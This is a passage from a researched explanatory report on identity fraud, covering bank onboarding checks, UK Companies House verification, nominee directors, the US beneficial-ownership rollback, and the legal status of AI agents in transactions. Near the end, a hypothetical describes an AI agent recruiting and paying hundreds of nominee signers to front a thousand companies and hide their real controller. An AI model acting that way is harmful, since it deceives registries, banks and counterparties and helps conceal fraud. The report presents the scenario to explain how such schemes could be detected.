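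Other figures measure attempts. Bulatov's *The AI fraud scheme scammers use to bypass verification systems* cites the credit bureau TransUnion's finding that 8.3% of attempts to create an online account in the first half of 2025 were suspected fraud. Lemonnier reports that about 2% of the documents submitted to his company's customers came from template sellers or were artificially generated, and that one customer received 68 OnlyFake documents in a weekend. Bulatov, like Lemonnier, is a vendor, and both recommend the kind of product their companies sell.

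| Source | What it reports | Did accounts open? | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | Suspected AI-made identities in banks' reports | Yes, an unstated number | No total |
| American Banker | Prices, and a video of one successful attack | The video shows a passed check | None |
| TransUnion, cited by Bulatov | 8.3% of account creation attempts suspected | Not stated | None |
| Lemonnier | About 2% of submitted documents | Not stated | None |

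Multiplying any of these percentages by a bank's number of customers would not measure fraud, because a suspected attempt may come from an honest person with a new phone, and a detected forgery has normally failed.

### What monitoring can catch

A bank can still detect a false customer after opening the account. FinCEN's alert describes two ways banks have detected AI-made documents. Some re-examined the documents used to open an account and found, for example, that a customer's portrait matched an image in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Others investigated an account because of unusual activity and then discovered the false document.

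The first method works only if the bank kept the picture. US rules require the bank to record a description of any document it relied on, including the type, number and dates, but they don't require it to keep a copy. A bank that kept only the required description would have no image to search for.

Warning signs in an account's behaviour include logins from unexpected places, a burst of transactions on a new account, many rejected payments, and incoming money that is immediately sent out in a way that is hard to reverse. Another is coordinated activity among similar accounts, which can expose large-scale fraud because a hundred false customers controlled by one person may behave alike even if each has perfect papers. But a bank can see that pattern only among its own accounts, and a careful fraudster can spread false accounts across several banks.

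To recognise unusual behaviour, a bank needs to know what is normal for the customer. The Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), which introduced the current US rule, explains that the information a bank gathers when it opens an account provides the baseline for judging later activity. A customer who lies convincingly at the start therefore also influences what will look suspicious later. If an impostor says that the company owns land in Virginia and expects to sell a plot, a single large payment from a builder will match what the bank expects.

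The quick transfer abroad that follows is more suspicious, but a British company would have good reason to send the proceeds of a sale home. And the bank may not notice until the builder's money is already in another country. Reporting the transfer to FinCEN may help investigators, but it doesn't recover the money.

Monitoring is weakest against a false customer who behaves well. Someone building up a synthetic identity pays on time and keeps to ordinary amounts to look like a good borrower. A nominee who runs an account as instructed is also hard to detect, because the bank sees the payments but not the person giving the instructions. Payment records alone seldom show that a customer with ordinary habits doesn't exist, though banks can learn a lot from where money goes, particularly when they share what they find with each other or with investigators.

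## Names on company registers

The extract from the UK register is the builder's main evidence of who runs the company selling the plot. Even an exact copy of the register may be wrong about this, because a registrar can record a name without checking whether it belongs to a real person.

### When the registrar took people's word for it

Until recently, clerks at Companies House had no power to refuse a director whose name was obviously false. *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), a comment by the British anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. Names like these do little harm, because nobody is likely to lend money to someone using them. But the clerks also couldn't refuse an invented director with an ordinary name and a plausible address, and nobody reading the register could have told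 that director from a real one.

Other entries used real people's details without their knowledge. Companies House gained the power to remove such details in March 2024. By the end of March 2026, it had removed 151,000 registered office addresses and 119,000 officers' addresses, and redacted 77,900 incorporation documents containing personal data used without consent. A company registered at a stranger's home can leave the householder with a damaged credit rating and demands for the company's debts, according to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), which also gives these figures.

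Unverified statements still have some value because they record what a company claimed and when, which can help an investigator prove a lie later. But people searched the register 16 billion times in 2025, according to Spotlight on Corruption, and most of them presumably wanted to know who actually ran a company.

### What changed in November 2025

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar at Companies House powers to question and remove information, and it requires directors and people with significant control (PSCs) to prove who they are. Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025, after a voluntary period in which more than a million people verified their identities.

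In the UK, directors must now verify their identities before their company can be formed, and an existing company can't appoint an unverified director. People with significant control (PSCs) have 14 days to verify after the company is formed or after they become a PSC. Existing directors had until their company's next confirmation statement, a yearly filing that confirms the company's details are up to date. The last of those deadlines fell on 17 November 2026, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026).

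The 14 days allow a company to exist and start trading before the person who controls it has verified their identity. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines a PSC as someone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions, even without formal ownership. The company decides whom to name as a PSC, and verification, like a bank's ownership check, doesn't test whether it named the right person.

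To be verified, a person proves their identity once and receives an 11-character personal code. They then use the code to link their identity to each post they hold, and the register shows them as verified in that post. They don't have to repeat the check when their passport expires. So the builder can infer from a verified status only that somebody once produced acceptable evidence in that name.

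### Two routes to a personal code

People can verify their identity directly through GOV.UK One Login, the government's service for signing in to its websites. The *Identity Verification Guide* (2025), from the accountancy firm Cooper Parry, lists three ways to do this: a phone app, a web browser, or a face-to-face visit to a Post Office. The check links the person to a main identity document, such as a passport or driving licence. Anyone who chooses the Post Office enters their document details online first.

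The other route is through an authorised corporate service provider. Companies House (2025) gives company formation agents, accountants, solicitors and chartered secretaries as examples. The provider must follow a published standard, which lets it use software or a human examiner.

If the provider uses software, the applicant needs only one photographic document. The software has to validate the document's physical security features, such as holograms, and any cryptographic ones. A passport chip carries data that the issuer has signed, so a forger can't pass a chip check with just a perfect picture of a passport. If a document has no chip, as with many driving licences, the software has to rely on the document's appearance.

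A human examiner, working in person or remotely, needs two documents. At least one must be photographic, but the other can be a bank statement or utility bill. Examiners must be trained to detect false documents, and they must contact the issuer or another authoritative source if they have doubts. A human check seems the weaker option against AI-assisted forgery when the applicant is remote, because the examiner may have only pictures of a passport and a bill. A good forgery won't raise doubts, so the examiner won't contact the issuer.

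The provider must compare the applicant's face with the photograph, whichever method it uses. In a remote check, it must also establish that the applicant is a real person and see their face clearly. The standard doesn't require the provider's software to have passed any laboratory test for presentation or injection attacks.

The standard does address synthetic identities. Providers should ask for more documents if the evidence doesn't confirm the applicant's addresses over the past 12 months, and should look for traces of a real person, such as recent card payments, council tax bills or a passport used for travel. These checks should stop an identity made up last week, but a fraudster who has spent two years building up a credit file could probably produce most of these traces.

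The provider keeps copies of the evidence for seven years. It sends Companies House the applicant's details, the numbers of the main documents and a declaration that it has done the checks, but no pictures. Companies House would therefore find it hard to notice if one face appeared under ten names at ten providers.

### Who supervises the providers

A provider must be registered with a UK anti-money-laundering supervisor, according to Companies House's *Verifying with an Authorised Corporate Service Provider (ACSP)*. The supervisor is a professional body for many accountants and solicitors, and HMRC, the tax authority, for many formation agents. The applicant can be in any country.

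By the end of March 2026, providers had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of everyone with a personal code. By then, Companies House had withdrawn the authorisation of 56 providers and suspended 74. Its June 2026 report to Parliament lists "complicit" providers among the common ways people abuse the register, along with front directors (nominees). A complicit provider does the same job for a fraudster as a corrupt notary. Even honest providers have a conflict of interest, because they are paid by the people they are supposed to screen.

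The same report describes three connected firms that, as unsupervised agents, helped register more than 11,000 UK companies for overseas clients, mostly in China. The firms did no anti-money-laundering checks and had never registered with HMRC. Investigators found mail piling up at a single address that many of the companies shared. The High Court has since shut the three firms down, and more than half of the companies they registered have faced enforcement action. The firms operated outside the rules altogether, so the case provides little evidence about how well authorised providers behave, but it does show how many companies one small operation could put on the register before anybody stopped it.

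### The first year's results

Companies House reported in November 2026 that around 90% of live companies had complied and that it had verified more than 12 million appointments. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that on 11 November 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. One person can hold several appointments, so the exact total of 12.18 million is not a count of people. In June, Companies House had expected to verify 6 to 7 million people by November.

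The register holds about 5.5 million companies, so if 88.1% had complied, about 650,000 had not. Companies House says that all of them will have complied, or be on a path to compliance or enforcement, by the end of March 2027. It also plans to add a note to the public register where someone has missed the deadline, but has given no start date. These notes would help the builder more than the percentage does, because they would show whether someone at the company selling the plot had missed the deadline.

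Verification also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for PSCs. Most of these errors were probably honest mistakes, but finding them was still a modest gain, since a wrong birth date can send an investigator after the wrong person.

In the week before checks became compulsory, Companies House accepted 18,500 changes of director, 68% more than a year earlier, and 15,300 changes of person with significant control (PSC), up 62%. From then until the end of March, applications to strike companies off the register rose by 24%. Some of these people may have been leaving because they couldn't pass the check, though others were surely tidying up records they had neglected for years.

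The Insolvency Service obtained its first convictions for verification offences on 16 September 2026. The agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that magistrates fined three directors of two small companies between £80 and £307, plus costs. Two had continued to act as directors without verifying their identities. The third had verified, but had let an unverified colleague continue as a director. Both unverified directors completed the check before the hearing, so these cases involved late verification rather than false identities.

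### Why compliance doesn't measure fraud

The compliance rate counts everyone who passed the checks, including any fraudster with a good enough forgery, so 90% compliance does not mean a register is 90% of the way to being clean. Weaker checks can even raise the rate. If 1% of directors on a register are impostors and all the others pass, the rate is 99% when the checks catch every impostor and 100% when they catch none.

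To measure how much fraud was stopped, one would need to know how many people failed to verify under a false identity and how many succeeded. The first number is hard to get because many of the failed attempts that providers record will come from honest people with the wrong papers, and the second is even harder to get. Spotlight on Corruption makes the related point that honest people comply first. They are most of the register, so one can learn little from millions of personal codes about the minority the reform targets.

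The checks also don't cover everyone. Spotlight on Corruption noted in June that the government had given no timetable for extending them to limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, or the officers of companies that control other companies. An owner who wants to stay hidden may use one of these. People who file documents for a company are also meant to verify their identity, but according to the progress report, also from June, the regulations for that were still to come.

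Verifying a director's identity does not make a company's filings true. The High Court shut down five companies that had filed false accounts, some of them forged, claiming turnovers of up to £642 million. The companies had no genuine business and had named reputable accountants and solicitors as their auditors without telling them. A director with a personal code could still file the same accounts, although investigators would have a better idea of whom to look for.

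Companies House has other ways to find such companies, including data it shares with HMRC and the Insolvency Service. It also joined the National Fraud Database in September (Liang, 2026, *Companies House gains access to UK’s National Fraud Database*).

### What 33,675 overdue companies might mean

Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* looks at companies that stopped filing, rather than counting the people who passed verification. A company can't file its confirmation statement until every director has verified their identity, so a company with an invented director should be unable to file. Shareflo sells company-compliance software and has an interest in the result, but the approach is good.

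It started with more than 3 million active private companies and narrowed them down:

| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| At least a month overdue on 1 September 2026, not similarly late a year before, with at least one human director | 52,397 |
| Filed by 19 September | 13,401 |
| Still overdue | 38,996 |
| Of those, every director had verified elsewhere | 5,321 |
| At least one director with no evidence of verification | 33,675 |

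The best evidence for Shareflo's reading is the pattern of delay. The number of companies between one and twelve months late rose by 138.5% in a year, while short delays rose only modestly and very long ones hardly changed. So the new requirement almost certainly caused much of the increase. But we can't tell from this why these companies got stuck, and Shareflo says it hasn't shown any particular company to be fraudulent.

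Many explanations are more ordinary. A quarter of the original group filed within three weeks. Some of the rest may have stopped trading, or have one director out of four who ignores email. The directors whom magistrates fined in September fit the profile fairly well, with an overdue confirmation statement and an unverified director, but they could prove who they were.

The last step in the table also looks weak. A director shows up as verified only after linking their code to a post, which they normally do when the company files. Someone with a single directorship who has a code, but whose company is filing late for another reason, would seem to count as having "no evidence". At the end of March, Companies House had issued 3.81 million codes but linked only 3.74 million appointments, so at least about 70,000 people had a code they hadn't yet used.

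The figure of 33,675 overstates the number of companies with invented directors, probably by a lot. Total fraud could still be higher, because the figure leaves out every fraudster who passed the check or paid a real person to take it. It would be sensible to write to the companies on the list.

### The WebFiling flaw

In October 2025, a month before the checks became compulsory, Companies House updated WebFiling, its online filing service, and introduced a security flaw. Until 13 March 2026, someone logged in for one company could get into another company's private pages without its code or any technical skill. A company services provider found the flaw and got no response from Companies House, so he went to Dan Neidle, a tax lawyer and campaigner. Companies House shut the service down soon after Neidle raised the alarm, and he then made the story public in *Companies House flaw exposed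 five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026).

Companies House confirmed that an intruder could see directors' home addresses and full dates of birth, and could file new accounts or a change of director. It said nobody could have altered documents already on file, extracted data in bulk, or accessed passwords or the evidence from identity checks. The service came back on 16 March, and the next day Companies House emailed all companies to ask them to check their records.

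At that point Companies House had no confirmed reports of misuse. Neidle thought this was little reassurance after five months, and his own test supports him. When the finder changed Neidle's details, with permission, the confirmation went to the finder instead of Neidle, so a real victim might not have noticed the change. Neidle's security advisers thought Companies House should be able to identify who had opened unrelated companies' pages from ordinary system logs, if it had kept them.

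Identity checks were compulsory for almost four of the five months, but they could do very little about this. They establish who the directors are, and the flaw affected who could act for the company, so a company whose directors had all verified their identities was as exposed as any other. The new rules may have made it harder for an intruder to add a director after 18 November, because the person added should have needed to be verified, but changing a registered office or filing false accounts did not require a verified person.

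This matters to the builder because an extract taken after such an intrusion would still be genuine. If the filing history showed a change of director or address a few weeks before the sale, the builder would have good reason to contact the company using its earlier contact details. Companies can protect themselves a little by signing up for the register's free email alerts about each new filing.

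### The United States stops asking

The US government has nearly abandoned its own attempt to find out who owns companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that also writes the banks' rules. The reports went into a government database that was not open to the public, so the builder could never have looked anyone up in it.

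Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, describe how FinCEN ended most ownership reporting. The requirement for companies to report their owners took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. In March 2025, after a year of court fights, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every domestic company, leaving about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in a US state. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. The foreign companies still covered needn't report owners who are US persons, and FinCEN will delete the information it has already collected about Americans and domestic companies.

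A UK company that sells one plot in Virginia may not have to report, since owning land there doesn't necessarily require it to register in the state. The UK is much stricter with foreign companies that own British land. They have to give Companies House the names of their beneficial owners, and until they do, they can't easily sell, lease or borrow against the land.

### Treasury's reasons and the critics' case

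Treasury's main reason for exempting domestic companies is cost. The interim rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), cites an estimate of $21.7 billion in labour for first reports in the first year, or roughly $680 per company. It also argues that most affected companies are small and the vast majority are legitimate. The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and "would not be highly useful" to law enforcement. The Secretary determined that both conditions were true of all domestic companies. When the final rule came out, Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that it removed a burden "without compromising our national security".

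The cost was real, though FinCEN expected it to fall to about $5.6 billion a year once existing companies had reported. The argument that most companies are legitimate is weaker. That is true in every country, and of bank customers too, but it makes sense to ask everyone because nobody can identify the dishonest ones beforehand.

FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, a statement by a group that campaigns for financial transparency, disputes the claim about usefulness. It quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association, who says the exemption has "significantly hindered" prosecutors investigating shell companies (companies with little or no business of their own). It also points out that Treasury justified the narrower rule by citing the threat from foreign criminals, even though they commonly use US companies. This looks like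 the most damaging objection, because the rule depends on where a company was formed. A foreign criminal can avoid reporting by forming a company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one there.

Critics can overstate what the country has lost, because companies wrote their own reports to FinCEN and a criminal could name a front in one as easily as on a bank's form. But filing a false report was itself an offence, and even a front's name gives investigators somebody to question.

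On 27 October 2026 a group of mostly Democratic-led states sued to overturn the rule and stop the deletion of data. They argue in their complaint that the executive branch "cannot repeal a law by rulemaking" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*). According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, domestic companies remain exempt while the case continues, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting data. GAO, Congress's auditor, found a smaller fault. According to its *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), the rule should have waited 60 days before taking effect.

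In June, Republican attorneys general from more than two dozen other states asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the Act itself, arguing that regulating companies is the states' job, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

### What a state asks

States generally require very little information to form a company. Someone files a short document with a state office, usually the secretary of state. In Delaware, the document for a limited liability company must give the company's name and the name and address of its registered agent, who accepts legal papers on its behalf. It doesn't have to name an owner or a manager. The signer may work for a formation service, and state offices generally don't check the signer's identity.

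| | UK company | Delaware limited liability company |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Directors, named publicly | Needn't be named |
| Who controls it | PSCs, named publicly by the company | Not on the public record, and no report to FinCEN |
| Identity check when it is formed | Directors before, PSCs within 14 days | None by the state |
| Where an investigator can start | Verified people | The registered agent, or the company's bank |

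New York has tried to do more with its LLC Transparency Act, the first state law of its kind. The Act is now in force, but it is narrower than its drafters intended, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). For most US companies, the bank is now the only institution that routinely asks who the owners are.

The European Union requires its members to keep registers of beneficial owners. In 2022 its Court of Justice struck down general public access to them as too great an intrusion on owners' privacy, and a 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. Someone about to do business with a company can also qualify if they want to rule out a link to money laundering, so a builder buying from an EU company might be able to see the owner's name, but would have to apply.

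## Verified people who are not in control

Identity checks can't expose a nominee director, because the nominee's passport and face are genuine and the only lie is about who controls the company.

A nominee whom the company has properly appointed can normally bind it, so the builder may well get the land, whereas a builder who pays an impostor may get nothing because the impostor has no right to sell the plot. But if a problem with the nominee's sale emerges later, the builder will have a claim against a company whose only known director has no money and doesn't know where the payment went.

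### Lending a name or an account

A money mule lets someone else use their bank account, or moves money through it on someone else's instructions, sometimes without knowing that the money is stolen. The same person can also be a nominee, who lends their name. In both roles, someone else makes the decisions and usually gets the profit.

Nominees can be used honestly. HMRC's guidance for its inspectors, *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*, gives the legal example of a developer who buys up a large area through nominee companies so that landowners don't hold out for more. The nominee still has all the legal duties of a director, and a firm that supplies nominees must find out who the beneficial owner is. Anyone who controls the company through a nominee should also appear on the register as a person with significant control (PSC). Unlike a concealed nominee, who claims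 to be the controller, a lawful nominee leaves the controller's name wherever the law requires it.

The register lists a nominee as a director like any other, so readers can't easily tell which directors are nominees. Tax Policy Associates' *Companies House is a giant fraud robot* (2023) points out that UK company law has no "nominee director". The person giving the orders is a "shadow director" and is just as liable as the one on the register.

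### Donna, Kelly and the ghost directors

"Muppets" is Neidle's word for real people who front companies they don't control. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) follows two British women, Donna and Kelly. On Facebook, Donna offered £450 a time, up to four times, to anyone with a passport or driving licence and proof of address. She also mentioned £110 for each referral. Dozens of people responded. Kelly asked for information in March 2023 and was a director of at least four companies by early May. By mid-October she had resigned from all four, and people living in the Philippines had replaced her.

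Tax Policy Associates counts 23 such appointments for Donna, although the database it used lists only nine as certain. The companies were part of a fraud in which organisers create thousands of tiny companies to claim tax incentives they aren't entitled to. HMRC had tried to stop this by limiting the incentives to companies with UK directors, so the organisers hired UK directors. Once a company was running, they could switch to directors who cost less and were harder to trace.

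Both women declared that they controlled their companies. Tax Policy Associates thinks they knew nothing about the tax fraud, but notes that recklessly or intentionally making a false declaration is itself a crime.

*Criminal network behind UK mini-marts enables migrants to work illegally*, a BBC undercover investigation from early November 2025, found that shopkeepers paid nominees, or "ghost directors", £250 to £300 a month to put a shop in the nominee's name. The shops were often for asylum seekers who had no right to work. Four of the nominees held more than 100 directorships. One shopkeeper said that illegal tobacco could bring in up to £3,000 a week, so the fee was a minor expense. In a follow-up, the BBC filmed a self-described "accountant" who belonged to the same group.

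### A director who was also the listed controller

Nominees also work at the respectable end of the market. Finance Uncovered's *The British accountant, his mother and the Uzbek millions* describes Lemixton Solutions, whose director, only shareholder and person with significant control (PSC) was a 71-year-old woman in Kent. Lemixton's accounts listed it as dormant, but Uzbekistan's procurement register showed that it had won 63 state tenders since 2022, worth about $24.7 million.

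Her son's corporate services agency said she was a nominee for a client who held a general power of attorney, and that she had never signed the Uzbek contracts, which carried copies of her signature. The agency called the affair "a major fraud for us". She resigned in December 2025, on the day reporters first spoke to the agency. A later filing disclosed that a trust had owned the company, but the ultimate owner is still unclear.

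The trust exposes a gap in the rules. As Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* explains, the UK register covers who controls a company but not who profits from it. A trustee may truthfully claim to control the shares while someone else receives all the money. Anyone with influence over the trustee should be on the register too, but the terms of a trust are usually private, so outsiders can't tell whether such a person exists.

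Finance Uncovered argues that disputes about people with significant control (PSCs) are usually about who has control and seldom involve stolen or invented identities. One firm, for example, named an airport driver in Georgia as its controller. The driver told reporters that he did control the firm but couldn't answer questions just then. Within a week, the firm had filed papers saying he no longer controlled it. However, investigative journalists tend to find cases like this because they can interview a real person but not an invented one.

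### Companies with no UK director

Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director are 17× more likely to show …* (2025) is about directors whom British authorities can hardly reach. In a random sample of 209,431 active companies from the 5.1 million on the register, 17.8% had only directors who lived abroad, which implies about 900,000 such companies.

The researchers treated a default address as a sign of fraud. Companies House gives a company one of these when someone complains that the company is using their address without permission. The researchers found default addresses at 1.2% of the companies with no UK director and 0.07% of the others, so the first group was about 17 times as likely to have one, or between 14 and 20 times allowing for sampling error.

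Both rates are small, although the ratio between them is large. Applied to the whole register, they would give about 11,000 flagged companies without a UK director and 3,000 with one. Graham Barrow, an independent fraud investigator, used a stricter test and included dissolved companies. He counted 51,910 companies for which Companies House had replaced three addresses on the same day. Of these, 30,662 had only foreign directors. Companies with only foreign directors were more than six times as likely as others to meet his test.

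None of this shows that having foreign directors causes fraud. Someone abroad who forms a UK company is more likely to have to borrow the UK address it needs, so a test based on borrowed addresses will probably pick out foreign-run companies for that reason alone. The researchers also counted as foreign the 19.4% of directors who said they lived in the UK but gave a foreign address. Classifying them that way may be right, but the contradiction is suspicious in itself, so including them could have widened the gap. Companies with no UK director were twice as likely to file their confirmation statement late, but no more likely to file their accounts late.

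The study also can't identify nominees. While Donna was their director, her companies would have been in the group with a UK director, which looks safer. Tax Policy Associates wants every company to have either a UK director or a UK-regulated agent who answers for its filings. The agent seems the better option, since requiring a UK director created the demand for Donna.

### Whether fraud moves to real people

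In February 2025 Tax Policy Associates thought that most fraudulent companies still had invented directors, because these were easier and cheaper. It predicted that identity checks would bring a large increase in muppets. The argument goes like this:

1. Checks make an invented or stolen identity more expensive to use.
2. A willing real person will do instead.
3. Fraudsters will pay for that person rather than give up.

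Whether the first premise holds depends on how the passport is checked. If a phone photo of a forged passport is accepted, inventing a director is still cheap, and there is no need to hire a nominee like Donna. Inventing one costs much more if the check reads the passport's chip. A shift towards nominees would therefore be partly a sign that the checks were working.

The second is true of shell companies, where almost any name will do, but much less true of the Virginia plot. An impostor has to pass as the director of the company that already owns the land, so a stranger with a genuine passport in another name is no use.

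The third concerns cost. *Cleaning Up the High Streets* (2026), a report by the APPG on Anti-Corruption and Responsible Tax, a group of UK parliamentarians, puts the fees for forming and dissolving a company at £100 and £13. Paying a nominee £450 makes the company about five times as expensive. The extra expense hardly matters to a shop selling illegal tobacco, but it should deter some people who need thousands of throwaway companies. Even so, the organisers behind Donna's companies paid when HMRC insisted on UK directors, which is the best evidence that the prediction is realistic.

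More nominees wouldn't necessarily mean more fraud. Suppose there are 1,000 fraudulent companies, of which 800 have invented directors and 200 have nominees. After the checks begin, 100 of the 800 still get through, 300 switch to nominees and 400 give up. Nominees now front 500 of the 600 remaining companies, so their share has risen from 20% to 83%, although the number of fraudulent companies has fallen by 40%.

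### Evidence since November 2025

The prediction is still untested. Tax Policy Associates had posted no follow-up by July 2026, and Companies House gave no figure for nominees when it announced its one-year results. The ghost directors the BBC reported on were already operating before the checks became compulsory, and Lemixton's nominee had been in place since 2018.

The rush to change directors in the week before the deadline is also weak evidence for the prediction. Directors appointed before the deadline could delay verification for up to a year, but a fraudster who had hired a real person with a passport had no need to hurry. The rush fits better with people who couldn't verify their identity or wanted to put it off.

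Some of Shareflo's overdue companies may be late because their invented directors couldn't pass identity verification, but that wouldn't show that anyone hired real people to replace them. Cifas (2026), which runs the National Fraud Database, reports that identity fraud made up 59% of the cases its members recorded in the first half of 2026. Those members include banks, retailers and phone companies, so the figure is weak evidence about directors, but it does show that false and stolen identities are still heavily used elsewhere.

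Companies House could test the prediction by counting the new directors who join several unrelated companies and leave within months, as Kelly did, and comparing the numbers before and after the checks began.

### What a fraudster gives up by hiring someone

Real people have drawbacks for fraudsters that invented ones don't. They are scarcer, they can be questioned and punished, and their names can link one fraud to another.

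Scarcity alone is a weak defence, because one person can front many companies. South China Morning Post's *The worldwide network of sham directors* reported on 28 nominees who fronted more than 21,500 companies, an average of nearly 770 each. But anyone with 770 directorships is conspicuous. The Taipei Times (2016) reported a less concentrated case, in which more than 400 people in and around the English town of Consett had been directors of over 1,000 businesses. Having two or three directorships looks ordinary, but the organisers had to find more than 400 people, any of whom might talk to a reporter.

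Identity checks make this choice harder for a fraudster. The BBC's ghost directors changed their dates of birth and the spelling of their names from one company to the next. According to Solicitors Journal's *Companies House and the architecture of financial crime*, leaving out a middle name could be enough to stop anyone linking two directorships. Hiding such links should be harder when each person has a single verified identity.

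An IT worker in the Seychelles who was paid $250 a month to sign UK company papers as a nominee told reporters, "We only sign papers but we do not take the decisions" (Finance Uncovered's *Seychelles secrets*). He may not have known who made the decisions. BBC's *Criminals and sanctions-busters exploiting UK secrecy loophole* describes a firm linked to the same agency as the IT worker. The firm never paid a court fine after a shipwreck because the court couldn't identify its real owner.

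Punishment is the weakest part of the response so far, and linking a person's companies achieves little if nobody acts on the link. Tax Policy Associates wants well-publicised prosecutions and a warning on the Companies House website, with new directors having to type that they understand it. One reader replied that an acquaintance with a learning disability seemed to be caught up in such a scheme and needed protection. Both can be right, since some nominees are greedy and others are victims, but few have much to fear at present. According to Spotlight on Corruption, Companies House sent 983,000 letters about missing identity checks between November 2025 and May 2026, while its referrals had led to 19 investigations by June. One of the BBC's ghost directors was still registered as an active director a year after receiving a five-year ban.

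A hired person still seems to be a more expensive and riskier tool than an invented one, though how much riskier depends on whether anyone investigates.

### A thousand companies and one AI agent

In a hypothetical case, a human principal has an AI agent run 1,000 companies through 400 human signers, roughly the proportions in Consett. The agent recruits the signers, tells them what to sign and pays them. Each has a genuine passport and a matching face, and signs willingly. Companies House verifies them, banks open their accounts and notaries certify their signatures, all doing their jobs properly. The signers have authority to act because they are the directors. The only false statement is that nobody else controls the companies.

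The agent wouldn't make this cheap. At Donna's rate, 1,000 appointments would cost £450,000, on top of £100,000 to form the companies. What the agent replaces is the recruiter and the "accountant", who know both the signers and the principal and whom investigators would most like to question. (If investigators got hold of the agent's messages and payment records, though, they might learn more than a discreet accountant would tell them.)

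With every identity check passed, investigators would have to look at how the companies behave:

| What the companies share | Who could notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Money that ends up in the same place | Banks, each for its own customers | Companies in one group, or with one supplier |
| Addresses | Anyone searching the register | A formation agent's mail service |
| Devices or internet connections | Banks and Companies House | An accountant filing for many clients |
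| Timing of appointments and closures | Anyone searching the register | A formation agent filing in batches |

People already find suspicious companies this way. Tax Policy Associates spotted 74 that passed to Filipino owners on a single day in July 2023, each through an individually lawful transaction. Sayari's *Investigation Brief* mentions more than 150 businesses at one London home. Asian Trader reports that SmartSearch found 3,097 dissolved shops and salons with average lives of 170 to 194 days. Sayari and SmartSearch both sell software for this kind of search. A short life also has a simpler advantage, because a company that dissolves within a year needn't file accounts.

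An AI agent could probably keep varying addresses and dates for longer than a human organiser would. The money flows are harder to disguise, because the profits must eventually reach the principal. But if the 1,000 accounts are spread evenly over 50 banks, each bank has only 20 of them among its many customers.

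## Transactions carried out by an AI agent

Most people who use an AI agent are not trying to hide, as the organiser of the thousand companies was. Suppose the director of the company that owns the Virginia plot really does want to sell it, and tells an AI agent to find a buyer, negotiate the price, prepare the deed and pay the fees. The builder needs to know whether the company must honour what the agent agrees to, and how to check that the agent is acting on the director's instructions.

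### Whose act it is

In agency law, a principal authorizes another person to act for them and is bound by what that person does within their authority. If a director selling to a builder tells a colleague to accept any offer above $90,000, the colleague has actual authority to do so. The colleague may also have apparent authority, which depends on what the director has led the builder to believe. If the director introduced the colleague as the person in charge of the sale, an instruction the builder never heard about generally won't undo the deal. A colleague who claims authority they don't have may have to compensate the builder.

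AI agents resemble legal agents in many ways. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* gives three elements of agency: someone delegates a goal, leaves the method to the agent, and bears the legal consequences. The article argues that OpenClaw, software that lets AI agents work unattended, meets all three. That seems a fair description of what the software does, but American common law also requires an agent to be a person who agrees to act and owes duties to the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that US courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A program also has no money of its own to pay compensation.

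A person who uses an AI agent to carry out a transaction is normally bound by it under the statutes on electronic transactions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew the terms. An electronic signature binds a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any manner, such as by showing that a security procedure worked. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by programs if the law attributes the program's action to the person to be bound.

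If the director's AI agent emails an acceptance, the company can't escape the contract merely because no human read the email. The builder's difficulty is proving that the AI agent was the director's. An impostor's AI agent could send the same email, and the law would attribute it to the impostor.

It is less clear what happens when software does something its user neither asked for nor could have expected. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that dispute involved a small sum and a chatbot on the company's own website. An AI agent that sold land for half its value would raise harder questions, including whether the buyer should have noticed that something was wrong.

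When a company sells land, a human still has to sign, because a notary can't accept the director's AI agent as the signer. Giving the agent a power of attorney wouldn't help, since only a human can appear before the notary to sign under it.

### Manfred's company

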